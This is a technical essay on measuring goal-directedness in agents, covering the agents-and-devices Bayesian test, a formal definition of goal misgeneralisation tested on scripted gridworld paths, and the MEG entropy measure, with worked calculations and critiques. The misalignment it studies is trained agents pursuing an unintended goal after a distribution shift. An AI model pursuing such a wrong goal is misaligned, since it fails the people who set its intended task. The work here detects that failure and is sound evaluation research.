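Orseau and colleagues tried the method in a gridworld with walls and four candidate goals, which were red, green, blue and magenta balloons. The moving system was a triangle that the experimenters could steer along any path, so the trials demonstrate the method on behaviour they chose and do not test it on trained agents.

Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the likelihood, in nats. Lower scores are better, and a difference of one nat changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

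| Trajectory | Device model | Agent model | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | Device |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.49 | 30.30 (92.14 if the goal can't change) | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

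The circling system does the same few things in the same few contexts, which fits the device model. A goal of reaching any of the four balloons would not explain why it keeps turning. On the direct route to the magenta balloon, the agent model leads by 6.85 nats, or odds of nearly a thousand to one. This is the smallest lead among the trajectories that favour an agent, since a rule can also describe a short, direct path fairly simply.

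The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet the goal's lead over the rule is larger, at 11.49 nats. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and a rule based only on the next cell needs many exceptions to describe the route. The goal predicts most of the moves, and the error rate accounts for the rest. The method can therefore find a goal in clumsy behaviour, which a tester needs when an agent has lost some but not all of its competence.

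Orseau and colleagues remark that one might describe the wall-following system as wanting to avoid walls. A rule such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right" covers the behaviour without any such desire, and the comparison favours the device model by 17.24 nats. But the candidate goals were the four balloons and did not include wall avoidance, so the result shows only that the rule explains the behaviour better than those four goals do.

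### When the goal changes on the way

On the fifth path, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Much of this path looks like a mistake if the triangle has a single goal. If the agent model allows only one goal per run, it scores 92.14 nats, more than 27 nats worse than the device model.

Baker and colleagues had noted that people often change goals partway through a course of action. To allow for this, Orseau and colleagues use a switching prior, a technique they take from work on data compression by Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*. It averages over every possible sequence of goals. At step t, the agent draws a new goal with probability 1/(t + 1) and otherwise keeps the one it has. The weight of goal u then changes as follows:

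w_{u,t+1} = t/(t + 1) × (updated weight of u after step t) + 1/(t + 1) × (initial weight of u).

With N goals and T steps there are N^T possible sequences, but the running weights make it unnecessary to list them, so computation grows only in proportion to N × T. The closed form for the error rate doesn't combine well with switching, so Orseau and colleagues instead average over 50 fixed error rates between 0 and 1.

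Allowing the goal to change adds only a small penalty if it never does, at most ln(t + 1) nats at step t. Each change adds roughly ln(t + 1) + ln N nats, or about 4.4 nats for four goals at step 20. These penalties add up, so a system whose apparent goal changes every few steps still scores badly as an agent.

With switching, the agent model's score improves from 92.14 to 30.30, and it beats the device model by 34 nats. The weights also show that several goals remain possible after the triangle turns back, and that the path clearly indicates the green balloon only once the triangle has passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

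The verdict changed only because the agent model was broadened to let agents switch goals. This makes the comparison somewhat uneven, since the devices cannot switch rules partway through. A tester who suspects that a trained agent has several stored routines should allow switching in both models, or they may mistake a change of routine for a change of goal.

### Checking both models against random behaviour

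For the 100 random moves, the two-way comparison gives "device" a probability of 0.92, even though the moves followed no rule. The probability is high only because the device model fits less badly than the agent model. Choosing uniformly among four actions gives a log loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats per move, or about 138.6 nats for 100 moves, compared with 141.6 for the device model and 144.1 for the agent model. Uniform guessing therefore makes the observed moves about 20 times as probable as the device model does, and about 240 times as probable as the agent model does.

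Both models include nearly uniform guessing. A device may give all four actions equal probability in every context, and an agent with a high error rate moves almost at random. For this run, the best-fitting error rate was around 0.6. But unlike a plain random model, both models also spread their weight over many orderly behaviours that the moves contradict.

Even the result in favor of a device seems to depend partly on how the first move is scored. The published counts cover 99 moves and produce the score of 141.64 on their own, so the first move, which has no action before it, seems to add nothing to the device model's score. Adding ln 4 for that move would raise the score to about 143.0. If the agent model's score covers all 100 moves, the probability of "device" would then fall from 0.92 to about 0.75. Uniform guessing scores better than both models either way.

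The remedy is to add random behaviour as a third explanation. If all three are equally likely beforehand, their probabilities after the 100 moves are about 0.95 for random behaviour, 0.05 for a device and less than 0.01 for an agent. Adding this baseline doesn't change the conclusions in the clearer cases. Uniform guessing has a log loss of 34.7 nats on the 25 circling steps, compared with 18.0 for the device model. On the slow route its loss is 91.5 nats, and both other models do better.

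Researchers who model brains and behaviour already compare their models with simple baselines. *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models* includes a trivial model that predicts no change from one moment to the next, because the best of several models can still be poor. *Human orbitofrontal cortex signals decision outcomes to sensory cortex during behavioral adaptations* sets the chance level with simulated participants who press buttons at random, possibly with a preference for one option. A gridworld agent may similarly move at random but favour one direction, so a baseline that allows for this bias is safer than a uniform one.

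The third explanation, the baseline, is especially useful after a distribution shift. The two-way test would tend to classify both an agent that follows a stored route and an agent that wanders because it has lost its competence as devices. The baseline lets a tester see whether the agent still follows some rule or now acts almost at random.

### How the choice of goals and rules affects the verdict

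Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and on the two sets of explanations. The corridor shows how strong this dependence can be. Suppose the devices react to their exact position, as the lookup table did on the five-by-five board, instead of to the cell ahead and their last move. The straight run passes through ten different squares, each of which is a new context, so the device likelihood is (1/4)¹⁰, or about 1 in a million. With 400 candidate goals, the probability of "agent" rises from 0.17 to above 0.99. The two-route evidence favours an agent under all three device models.

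The goals are just as easy to manipulate. The general method allows rewards that depend on the whole history, so a tester could watch the circling system and then add following that exact path as a fifth goal. All 25 moves would be correct for that goal. The agent model's score would fall from 37.48 nats to about 4.9, below the device model's 18.01, and the circling system would be classified as an agent. Fixing the list of goals before looking at the trajectories prevents this.

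McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a general version of the problem in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. For every deterministic policy, some combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment makes that policy the only optimal one. The proof uses a world in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. Being optimal for some goal therefore can't distinguish agents from devices. McGregor, who co-devised the agents-and-devices method, and colleagues name this as a challenge for the Bayesian test.

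The theorem shows that a fitting goal always exists, but the test also accounts for how plausible that goal was beforehand, which depends on how the weights are set. A goal that merely copies one behaviour should share its weight with the goals that copy every other behaviour. The corridor allows 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of ten moves. If each had its own copying goal with equal weight, the goal that fitted the straight run would add only about 1 in 11.5 million to the run's probability, which is less than uniform guessing gives it. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't rank one attribution above another, and they doubt that such a copying goal would often be useful for explaining a real agent.

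The method still needs a way to set the weights. In the theoretical version, Orseau and colleagues give shorter descriptions more weight. A rule that takes ℓ bits to write as a computer program gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, following a scheme by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of universal prediction. But a device's program could itself contain a planner and a goal, so any agent is also a device, with a description that is longer by the code for the planner. That extra length is fixed, so it limits how strongly any trajectory, however long, can favour "agent".

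A speed prior, which also penalises long computation, loosens this limit because a device needs time to plan. But the agent model isn't penalised for its planning, so Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. As one possible correction, they suggest giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^−2ℓ, though they don't derive this weight. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* replaces the device weights with a rougher substitute, uniform sampling of policies, and describes the 2018 definition as more elegant.

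A goal that the system can't influence can make random behaviour look goal-directed, even when the tester lists that goal in advance. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Every action is then equally good, so a random walk looks the same as pursuing the goal. In the agents-and-devices calculation, such a goal gives every action the same probability, just as uniform guessing does. Adding one such goal to the four balloons lowers the agent model's score for the 100 random moves to about 140.2 nats, because the goal has no wrong actions and needs no error rate. The two-way test would then give a probability of about 0.8 that the random mover is an agent. Testers should therefore leave out such goals and keep random behaviour as a separate explanation.

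Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, likewise argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* objects that the 2018 method assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. These criticisms are right about what the probability means, but they don't make it arbitrary. Once a tester has fixed the goals, rules and weights, the trajectories can still contradict the tester's expectations. A careful tester would report the result under several reasonable device models, as in the corridor, and treat the question as undecided if the verdict changes between them. Langosco and colleagues used the 2018 method's two models, averaged over many trajectories, to define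 goal misgeneralisation.

Orseau and colleagues left open whether the verdicts agree with people's judgements. *Mental inference* describes a related experiment in which participants watched short animated videos and accurately judged, from a few seconds of movement, what an agent could represent in its mind. The accompanying model also treats the task as Bayesian inference over competing explanations. But the participants were judging what kind of mind an agent had, so the experiment doesn't test how people tell agents from devices.

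Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tests a goal explanation without comparing it to a rival device model. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the full state. The test checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its holding beliefs about the hidden state and acting optimally on them. This requires a model of the system's internal states, which its trajectories alone don't provide.

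## The gridworld experiment with four sets of trajectories

Comparing goals with rules gives a probability that a system is an agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent has the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues added a condition on reward, which turns the comparison into a definition of goal misgeneralisation. Let R be the intended reward function, and let p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ) be the probabilities that the agent model and the device model give to a trajectory τ. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if two conditions hold in the test environment:

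- its reward under R is low, and
- p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces.

Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate goal R′:

P(R′ | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R′) × P(R′).

The most probable R′ is the apparent goal.

The definition leaves several choices to the tester, including how low a return must be to count as "low". With a discount factor of 0.9, even a perfect agent earns only 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05 for reaching a marker thirty moves away, so a small return may only mean that the board is large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use *regret*, the shortfall from the best return possible on the same level. A perfect agent has zero regret however far away the marker is.

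"On average" is also ambiguous. Suppose the agent model gives one run a probability of 1/100 and the device model gives it 1/50. On a second, longer run, the agent model gives one in a hundred million and the device model one in a trillion. The device model has the higher average probability, because the probabilities for the short run are so much larger. But the agent model has the higher average log probability, because it is ahead by a factor of 10,000 on the second run and behind by only a factor of 2 on the first. Langosco and colleagues report their results as logarithms, so averaging the logarithms is the natural reading.

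The tester must also decide how an agent with goal R′ would behave. The paper mentions a common choice from inverse reinforcement learning, p_agt(τ | R′) ∝ exp(R′(τ)), where R′(τ) is the total reward of the run. If reaching the goal earns 1, a successful run is only about 2.7 times as probable as an unsuccessful one. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises that factor to about 22,000 without changing which policies are best, so the scale of the rewards matters. The paper also suggests training an agent on R′ and recording what it does, which it describes as intractable. The experiment used the error-prone planner from the 2018 agents-and-devices method.

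### Four scripts on one grid

Laurent Orseau, the lead author of that method, ran the experiment to a specification by Langosco and David Krueger. The gridworld is 20 by 20 squares with walls, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. The researchers fixed a start square s and a goal square g. For each trajectory they also drew a random start and a random goal position. Four scripts then produced the moves. In the table, which follows the paper's appendix, "marker" means the intended goal.

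| Set | Start | Marker | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Random | At g | Shortest path to g |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Random | Random | Shortest path to g |
| Capability failure | Random | At g | Random moves for 50 steps, but if the path meets the old route from s to g, it follows that route to g |
| Robust | Random | Random | Shortest path to the marker |

The second script imitates trained maze agents that kept going to where their goal had been in training. The third imitates a policy that has memorised one route and cannot navigate anywhere else.

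The agent model has one candidate goal for each accessible square, plus one for the marker wherever it is. All the goals have equal weight, and the goal can't change during a run. The device model consists of rules that react to the type of the next cell in the direction of the last move, which may be empty, a wall, the start or the goal. As the appendix describes them, devices have a single error rate, like agents, so repeating a simple path should not by itself make the path look goal-directed.

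The appendix doesn't specify whether a device's input also includes the direction of its last move, as it did for the 2018 devices. If it does, there are 16 contexts and about 4.3 billion deterministic rules. If it doesn't, there are 256 rules, and none of them can express "keep going the same way". A device would then be much worse at predicting a path with turns, so the agent model's lead depends partly on this detail.

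### Millions to one, and a near tie

The scores are again in nats, with lower scores better, and the odds come from the gap between them.

| Set | Agent model | Device model | Odds implied by the gap | Published probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 for an agent | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 for an agent | 0.9999 |
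| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 20 to 1 for a device | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 485 million to 1 for an agent | 0.9999 |

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the method distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from capability failure, and the first, second and fourth rows support "agent" by wide margins. These margins are wider than the published probabilities suggest. A probability of 0.9999 corresponds to odds of about 10,000 to 1, while the gaps imply odds hundreds or thousands of times higher. The paper may have cut the figures off at four digits or averaged the probabilities of separate runs, some of them short.

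The capability-failure row is much closer. Its two scores differ by 3 nats over about fifty moves, compared with about 16 nats for the misgeneralising paths. A 3-nat gap implies odds of about 20 to 1 against an agent, while the published 0.0674 corresponds to about 14 to 1, a difference that rounding in the two scores can explain. A tester who initially thought an agent twenty times as likely as a device would end up undecided about this set. To doubt the other sets, a tester would have to start with odds of millions to one against an agent.

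The paper doesn't give the number of trajectories in each set or any measure of spread. Without these, readers can't tell from the averages how many individual runs the method would have misclassified, or whether a few long runs produced most of the difference between two sets.

The main text and the appendix are also inconsistent about the in-distribution set. The main text describes a policy that solves a maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal, but in the appendix, each trajectory has a random start. This matters for the capability-failure set, because a random start is a distribution shift only if the start was fixed in training.

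The published scores fit the text better than the appendix. Under the appendix's rules, the in-distribution and misgeneralising paths both go from the same random start to g, so the agent model should score them almost equally. Counting g twice in the in-distribution set, once as a square and once as the marker, would improve the score by only ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats, but the published scores differ by 8.4 nats. Either the in-distribution runs used a fixed and fairly easy start, or the sets were drawn separately and were too small for the differences to average out.

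### Separating the wrong goal from the right one

The misgeneralising and robust sets both get 0.9999, as they should, because both scripts head straight for a goal. But this means a developer can't use the comparison with devices to tell whether the agent has learned the right goal.

Test reward is the simplest way to tell the robust script from the misgeneralising one. The robust script always reaches the marker, while the misgeneralising script reaches it only by accident, about 5% of the time if a path covers twenty of the 400 squares. The results table has no column for reward because the way the scripts are written already determines which one succeeds. With a trained agent, the experimenter would have to measure reward.

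The probabilities over goals provide a second way. Suppose a misgeneralising run has twenty moves, each with a single best action for any given goal. If all twenty are correct for g and ten of them also lead towards the marker, the run still favours g over the marker by a factor of 3¹⁰ × 184,756, or about ten billion, where 184,756 is the number of ways to choose ten moves out of twenty.

A single run can't fully identify the goal. On any one robust run, "go to the marker" and "go to the square where the marker is now" predict the same moves. Once the marker has been in several places, only the first goal fits all the runs. Similarly, a run down a corridor to g fits any square further along the corridor just as well, because the method scores moves and not where the run stops. A run that approaches g from another side rules those squares out. A tester therefore has to score all the runs together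 against one goal, instead of choosing the best goal for each run.

Reward alone can be misleading when an agent pursues the right goal badly. If the task had been to reach the blue balloon within fifty steps, and the agent had taken the 66-step route from the 2018 experiments, it would have received zero reward. Because its path would still look goal-directed, its behaviour would meet the formal definition of goal misgeneralisation, even though it was heading for the intended goal.

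The informal definition avoids this mistake because it requires the agent to appear to optimise a *different* reward. The formula omits that requirement, and checking the most probable goal restores it. Conference slides by Langosco and colleagues also describe the policy as "capable and goal-directed", but the formula has no separate term for capability.

Shah and colleagues compare their definition with this one and add a condition. In the test environment, the model must have the capabilities needed for the *intended* goal, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. If it could not have achieved the intended goal, they call the result a capability failure. Their definition excludes the slow walker. It also excludes an agent that skilfully reaches the old square but could not have found its way to the new one, which the formula would include.

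### Where the scripts fall short

Scripts produced all of these paths, without a neural network. Three of the scripts always follow shortest paths, and the agent model contains the exact goal behind each of them. The experiment therefore checks that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. A trained policy may hesitate, stay close to the walls or mix two goals, and the figure of 0.9999 doesn't estimate how often the method would classify such a policy correctly.

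The choice of devices as the alternative to goal pursuit also limits the result. A lookup table that assigns a move to each position could produce every path in the misgeneralising set, because g and the walls never move. The devices in this gridworld don't include such a table, because they have no access to their position. The slides describe the device model as giving the probability of a trajectory if the policy is *not* goal-directed, but that description is too broad for rules that react to four types of cell.

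Adding position tables would probably not change the verdict on a single run. As in the corridor, each move would need a new entry, so the tables would do no better than uniform guessing. The device model includes nearly uniform guessing, so its score of 30 nats implies paths of roughly twenty moves or more. Uniform guessing would score 27.7 nats on twenty moves, much worse than the agent model's 14.1.

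The result could reverse over many runs. Filling in a table for 400 squares takes at most 400 × ln 4 ≈ 555 nats, and only once. The agent model needs ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats every time two moves are equally good, because it gives each a probability of one half. If the policy always breaks such ties in the same way, the table overtakes the agent model after about 800 tied moves. This might take a very long time in a maze of narrow corridors, where ties are rare, but it could happen within a hundred runs on an open board.

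So the misgeneralisation result supports the claim that this policy goes to g from anywhere on this board, and it rules out simple reflexes. It doesn't show that the policy would find a way round a new wall. Testing that would require blocking its route.

### Weak skill and random movement

None of the four sets combines weak competence with a wrong goal. The capability-failure script leaves the marker at g, so those trajectories could not show whether a policy prefers the old square. But a real distribution shift may well reduce an agent's skill and expose a wrong goal at the same time.

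The formulas show how the method would cope. Take a run of twenty moves towards g with one best action at each step and 400 equally likely goals. The contribution of g alone gives these scores:

| Wrong moves out of 20 | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 21.9 |
| 7 | 28.0 |
| Uniform guessing | 27.7 |

With seven wrong moves, the goal no longer predicts the run better than guessing does, so a tester who scored each run separately could conclude that the agent had no goal. But if ten such runs all head for g, the joint score is about 215 nats, against 277 for guessing, which makes the goal clear again. As with the two corridor runs, the joint score includes the nats for picking g only once, and the same is true of most of the nats for learning the error rate. Joint scoring could therefore detect a wrong goal in a clumsy agent, although the experiment doesn't test this.

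In the capability-failure set, the device model beats the agent model but does not predict the moves noticeably better than chance. It scores 69 nats, while guessing uniformly among four actions for fifty moves scores 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69.3. If random behaviour were a third explanation with equal prior probability, it and the device model would share nearly all the probability, leaving about 0.04 for an agent. The published score is too rounded to show whether the device model or random behaviour would be more probable. The results still support the conclusion that these runs show no goal, but not that they follow a rule.

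The comparison with guessing is only approximate, because some runs in this set meet the old route and follow it to the marker, which hasn't moved. The set therefore contains some successes. A figure caption in the paper describes the failing policy differently again, as getting stuck. A policy that pushed against the same wall for fifty moves would score about 11 nats or lower under the device model, far below 69. Getting stuck and wandering are both capability failures, but the method would score them very differently.

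### A decision procedure

These corrections lead to a fuller procedure than the two conditions in the definition. The tester starts with boards on which the candidate goals lead to different squares and on which a reference agent can reach the marker. The next steps are:

1. Measure the regret under the intended reward function. If it is close to zero, the policy is robust on these boards.
2. If the regret is high, score all the runs jointly under the agent model, the device model and uniform guessing. The devices should include position tables as well as reflexes.
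3. If the agent model wins, find the most probable goal for the whole set of runs.
4. Count how many moves were best for that goal, and check separately whether the policy can still achieve the intended one.

The combinations lead to these verdicts:

| Regret | Best explanation | Most probable goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Not needed | Success on these boards |
| High | Uniform guessing | None | Capability failure |
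| High | Device model | None | Capability failure, with a stored rule still at work |
| High | Agent model | Intended goal | Right goal, weak competence |
| High | Agent model | Another goal, pursued well | Goal misgeneralisation |
| High | Agent model | Another goal, pursued badly | Both failures |

The fifth verdict follows the formula of Langosco and colleagues. The stricter definition by Shah and colleagues also requires a positive result from the capability check in step 4. Without one, the tester should report the wrong apparent goal but describe the cause of the failure as undetermined.

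The tester should also fix a minimum margin before looking at the runs. If that margin is 100 to 1 (4.6 nats), the three goal-directed sets pass easily, but the capability-failure set stays undecided between agent and device, and between device and guessing.

In practice, the agent model is the hardest part to build. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. On this grid, a tester has to find the best moves for about 400 goals, and including goals of visiting two squares in a given order would add nearly 160,000 more. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* also points out that the 2018 study tested its method only in small gridworlds.

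Langosco and colleagues also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since systems made up of several agents don't fit it naturally. For their own video-game agents, they proposed the apparent goals by hand instead of calculating the two models.

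## Grading how goal-directed a policy is

The comparison with devices produces a probability, which is close to 0 or 1 after a long run. In the gridworld experiment, three of the four sets received the same probability, 0.9999. A tester needs a finer scale to tell whether one policy pursues a goal more strongly than another, or whether a distribution shift has weakened the pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues' *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures, in nats, how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than chance does. It compares the goal only with random behaviour, not with devices.

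### The most random policy at each level of success

A goal predicts nothing until someone specifies how an agent with that goal would behave. The agents-and-devices method assumes optimal moves with a certain rate of errors. MEG relies instead on the principle of maximum entropy: among all the policies that achieve a given level of success, take the most random one, because it adds no further assumptions. Entropy measures how random a policy is:

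H(π) = −E_π[Σₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)].

The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which assigns a number to outcomes. For every expected utility u that some policy can attain, the tester finds the policy with the highest entropy among those that attain exactly u. Together these policies form a set M_U that covers every level of competence, from the worst possible to the best. The score uses the member of M_U that best predicts the observed policy π, and subtracts what uniform guessing among the |A| actions would achieve:

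MEG_U(π) = max_{π* ∈ M_U} E_π[Σₜ (ln π*(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/|A|))].

In the paper's running example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and makes one move. Utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The most random policy with expected utility u moves toward the cheese with probability (1 + u)/2, whichever side the cheese is on.

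Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, so its expected utility is 0.6. The best prediction is the policy in M_U with the same expected utility, which gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. The average for uniform guessing is ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the best prediction gives the cheese a probability of 1, so its average log probability is 0 and MEG is 0.69 nats.

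| Chance of heading for the cheese | Expected utility | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

A tester who has only trajectories can replace the expectation with an average over them. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased. It is for any model policy fixed in advance, but choosing the best one on the same runs slightly inflates the score. A mouse that moves at random has a true score of 0, but ten runs would give it about 0.05 nats on average, and 0.19 or more about 11% of the time. With a hundred runs, the average inflation falls to about 0.005.

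### Longer tasks

In a task with many moves, nobody could search all the policies at every level of utility. For Markov decision processes, MacDermott and colleagues prove that the most random policy at each level is unique and has a known form with a single free number, β. Working backwards from the last move, one computes

Qₜ(s, a) = E[Uₜ + (1/β) ln Σ_{a′} exp(β Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′))],

where s′ is the next state, and then

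π_β(a | s) = exp(β Qₜ(s, a)) / Σ_{a′} exp(β Qₜ(s, a′)).

Q is a softened estimate of how much utility will follow an action. When β is 0, the policy is random. A large positive β makes it choose the best action almost every time, and a negative β makes it steer away from the goal. For the 80% mouse, β is ln 2.

The algorithm starts with some β, computes π_β, and adjusts β in proportion to E_π[U] − E_{π_β}[U], the difference in expected utility between the observed policy and the model. It repeats this until the two expected utilities match. Prediction accuracy is a concave function of β, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. If the observed policy is optimal, the best β is infinite, and the algorithm approaches the right score without reaching it.

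That difference is the slope of the accuracy curve, and the curve is always 0 at β = 0. The observed policy therefore affects the curve only through its expected utility, so any two policies with the same expected utility get the same score for that goal. A mouse that always goes left when the cheese is on the left, but goes right only 60% of the time when it is on the right, also gets the cheese in 80% of runs and scores 0.19. In effect, MEG for a named goal converts average utility to a scale on which random behaviour is 0, so it doesn't distinguish a stored route from a plan if both succeed equally often.

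### What the definition guarantees

Doubling a utility function, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change what an agent should do, and it doesn't change MEG either. Simpler approaches lack this property. With β fixed at 1, a mouse that always gets the cheese would have an average log probability of −0.13, and doubling the utilities would raise it to −0.018. The gridworld formula that makes a run's probability proportional to exp(R′) is sensitive to scale in the same way. MEG searches over β, so doubling the utilities only halves the best β.

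MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG lies between 0 and the sum of ln |A| over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the only optimal one. When several actions are equally good, the most random successful policy spreads its choices among them, so even a perfect agent scores below the maximum.

The score is always 0 for a utility function whose value the agent's decisions can't affect, because all policies have the same expected utility and M_U contains only the uniform policy. This avoids a problem with the two-way test between agents and devices, where adding one goal that the agent couldn't influence could make 100 random moves look goal-directed.

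### Competence, difficulty and avoidance in one number

For a goal that a run either reaches or misses, with a fixed start and moves that have certain effects, the formulas reduce to something a tester can compute by hand. If the agent reaches the goal in a share p of its runs, and uniformly random moves would reach it in a share q, then

MEG = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

On the five-by-five board, the marker is six moves from the start, and the agent has five actions, counting standing still. If each run lasts six moves, 15 of the 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences reach the marker, so q ≈ 0.001. An agent that always reaches it scores ln(15,625/15) ≈ 6.95 nats. The memorised move list and the marker planner get the same score because both always succeed on the training board.

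An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 5.06 on this board, while the equally reliable mouse scores 0.19. The evidence is stronger on the board because random movement would almost never succeed there. Dividing each score by a perfect agent's score doesn't make them comparable, since it gives 73% for the board and 28% for the mouse. The same score can also come from different success rates. An agent could score 1.47 by reaching the marker in 30% of its runs, or by always reaching a goal that random moves would reach 23% of the time.

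Separating effort from skill requires an independent measure of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures an agent's capabilities separately, then compares its performance with what those capabilities would allow. A score of 1 means the agent fully uses its capabilities, and 0 means its performance is random.

The formula also gives a positive score when p is smaller than q. The mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as the one that seeks it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because MEG measures how unlikely the policy's performance is to be an accident, and reliable failure is no more accidental than reliable success. They also offer a signed version, which is negative when the policy does worse than random. The sign matters most when random moves would reach the goal about half the time, as they do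 for the mouse. On the five-by-five board, random moves almost never reach the marker, so an agent that avoids it scores close to 0 with or without the sign.

### Scoring shifted runs against two goals

MEG measures behaviour on the distribution of situations where the runs took place. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that true goals might predict behaviour across distribution shifts where spurious ones fail, but leave extending MEG in this way to future work. The calculation is easy on a small board. The tester scores the same runs from the shifted distribution once for the intended goal and once for each rival goal.

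Suppose the marker moves to (3,5) on the top edge. The marker and the old cell at (5,3) are both six moves from the start, and there are 15 shortest routes to each. The signed scores for four possible outcomes of ten runs are:

| Where the ten runs end | Score for the old cell | Score for the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Old cell 9 times, marker once | 5.93 | 0.37 |
| Marker 10 times | 0.00 | 6.95 |
| Old cell 3 times, elsewhere 7 times | 1.47 | 0.00 |
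| Elsewhere 10 times | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In training, both goals would have scored 6.95. The top row shows goal misgeneralisation after the shift, with one rival goal keeping most of its score while the intended goal loses nearly all of it. The marker still scores 0.37 because even one arrival in ten is far more than random moves would produce. The tester should therefore look at the gap between the scores rather than whether each is positive.

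Three runs that end at the old cell suggest that the agent is pursuing the same wrong goal with less skill. If every run ends elsewhere, the agent may have lost its competence, or it may be competently heading for a square that isn't among the candidate goals. MEG can't distinguish these two cases without more candidate goals.

The comparison is fair only because random moves are equally unlikely to reach either square. If the marker had moved to a square that random moves reach in one run out of ten, an agent that always went there would score ln 10 ≈ 2.3, two thirds lower than before.

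### When nobody knows the goal

If the tester has no single goal in mind, they can compute MEG for a class of utility functions and take the highest score. The class can include every utility function over some chosen *target variables*. Scale doesn't matter, so if "gets the cheese" is the only target variable for the mouse, there are effectively three functions to try: getting the cheese can have a higher utility than not getting it, a lower utility, or the same utility. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its parameters along with β. That search can stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

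The score depends heavily on the target variables. If they include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. The paper therefore advises against scoring a language model with respect to the text it writes. If the target variables leave out what the agent cares about, the score can be misleadingly low. For an agent that follows instructions, they must include the instruction, because the agent's behaviour makes little sense without it.

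A high score for a variable also doesn't show that it is the agent's final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions are related to a target only through certain intermediate variables, those variables score at least as high as the target. An agent that is goal-directed towards next week's state must therefore be goal-directed towards tomorrow's. This helps a tester who can't watch for a week, but it means the score can't separate a final goal from a necessary step towards it.

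Taking the maximum also favours narrow goals. Every training run on the five-by-five board ends at (5,3), so every run also reaches the right-hand edge. Random moves would reach the edge within six moves about 1.3% of the time, so "reach the edge" scores 4.36, while "reach (5,3)" scores 6.95. The narrower goal gets the higher score even if the agent wanted only the edge. Runs from other starting squares could correct this, because an agent that wanted only the edge would then arrive at other squares.

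### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a gridworld with four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it up one extra square. Each step is worth +10 at the goal, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-goal version, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units assigned a utility to each state.

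One experiment varied how often the policy made a random move instead of the best one. As this rate rose from 10% to 50%, the score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the unknown-goal score fell from 26.1 to 2.9. At 90% both were close to zero.

At an error rate of only 10%, the two versions differ tenfold. This is probably because the score for a known reward depends only on average reward, and the goal square is right beside the cliff, where a few errors sharply lower that average. A utility function without the penalty for falling off the cliff could account for the same moves much better. A tester who computed only the score for the environment's reward would have concluded that a policy making mostly optimal moves was barely goal-directed.

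The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to four, along the top row and down the last column:

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
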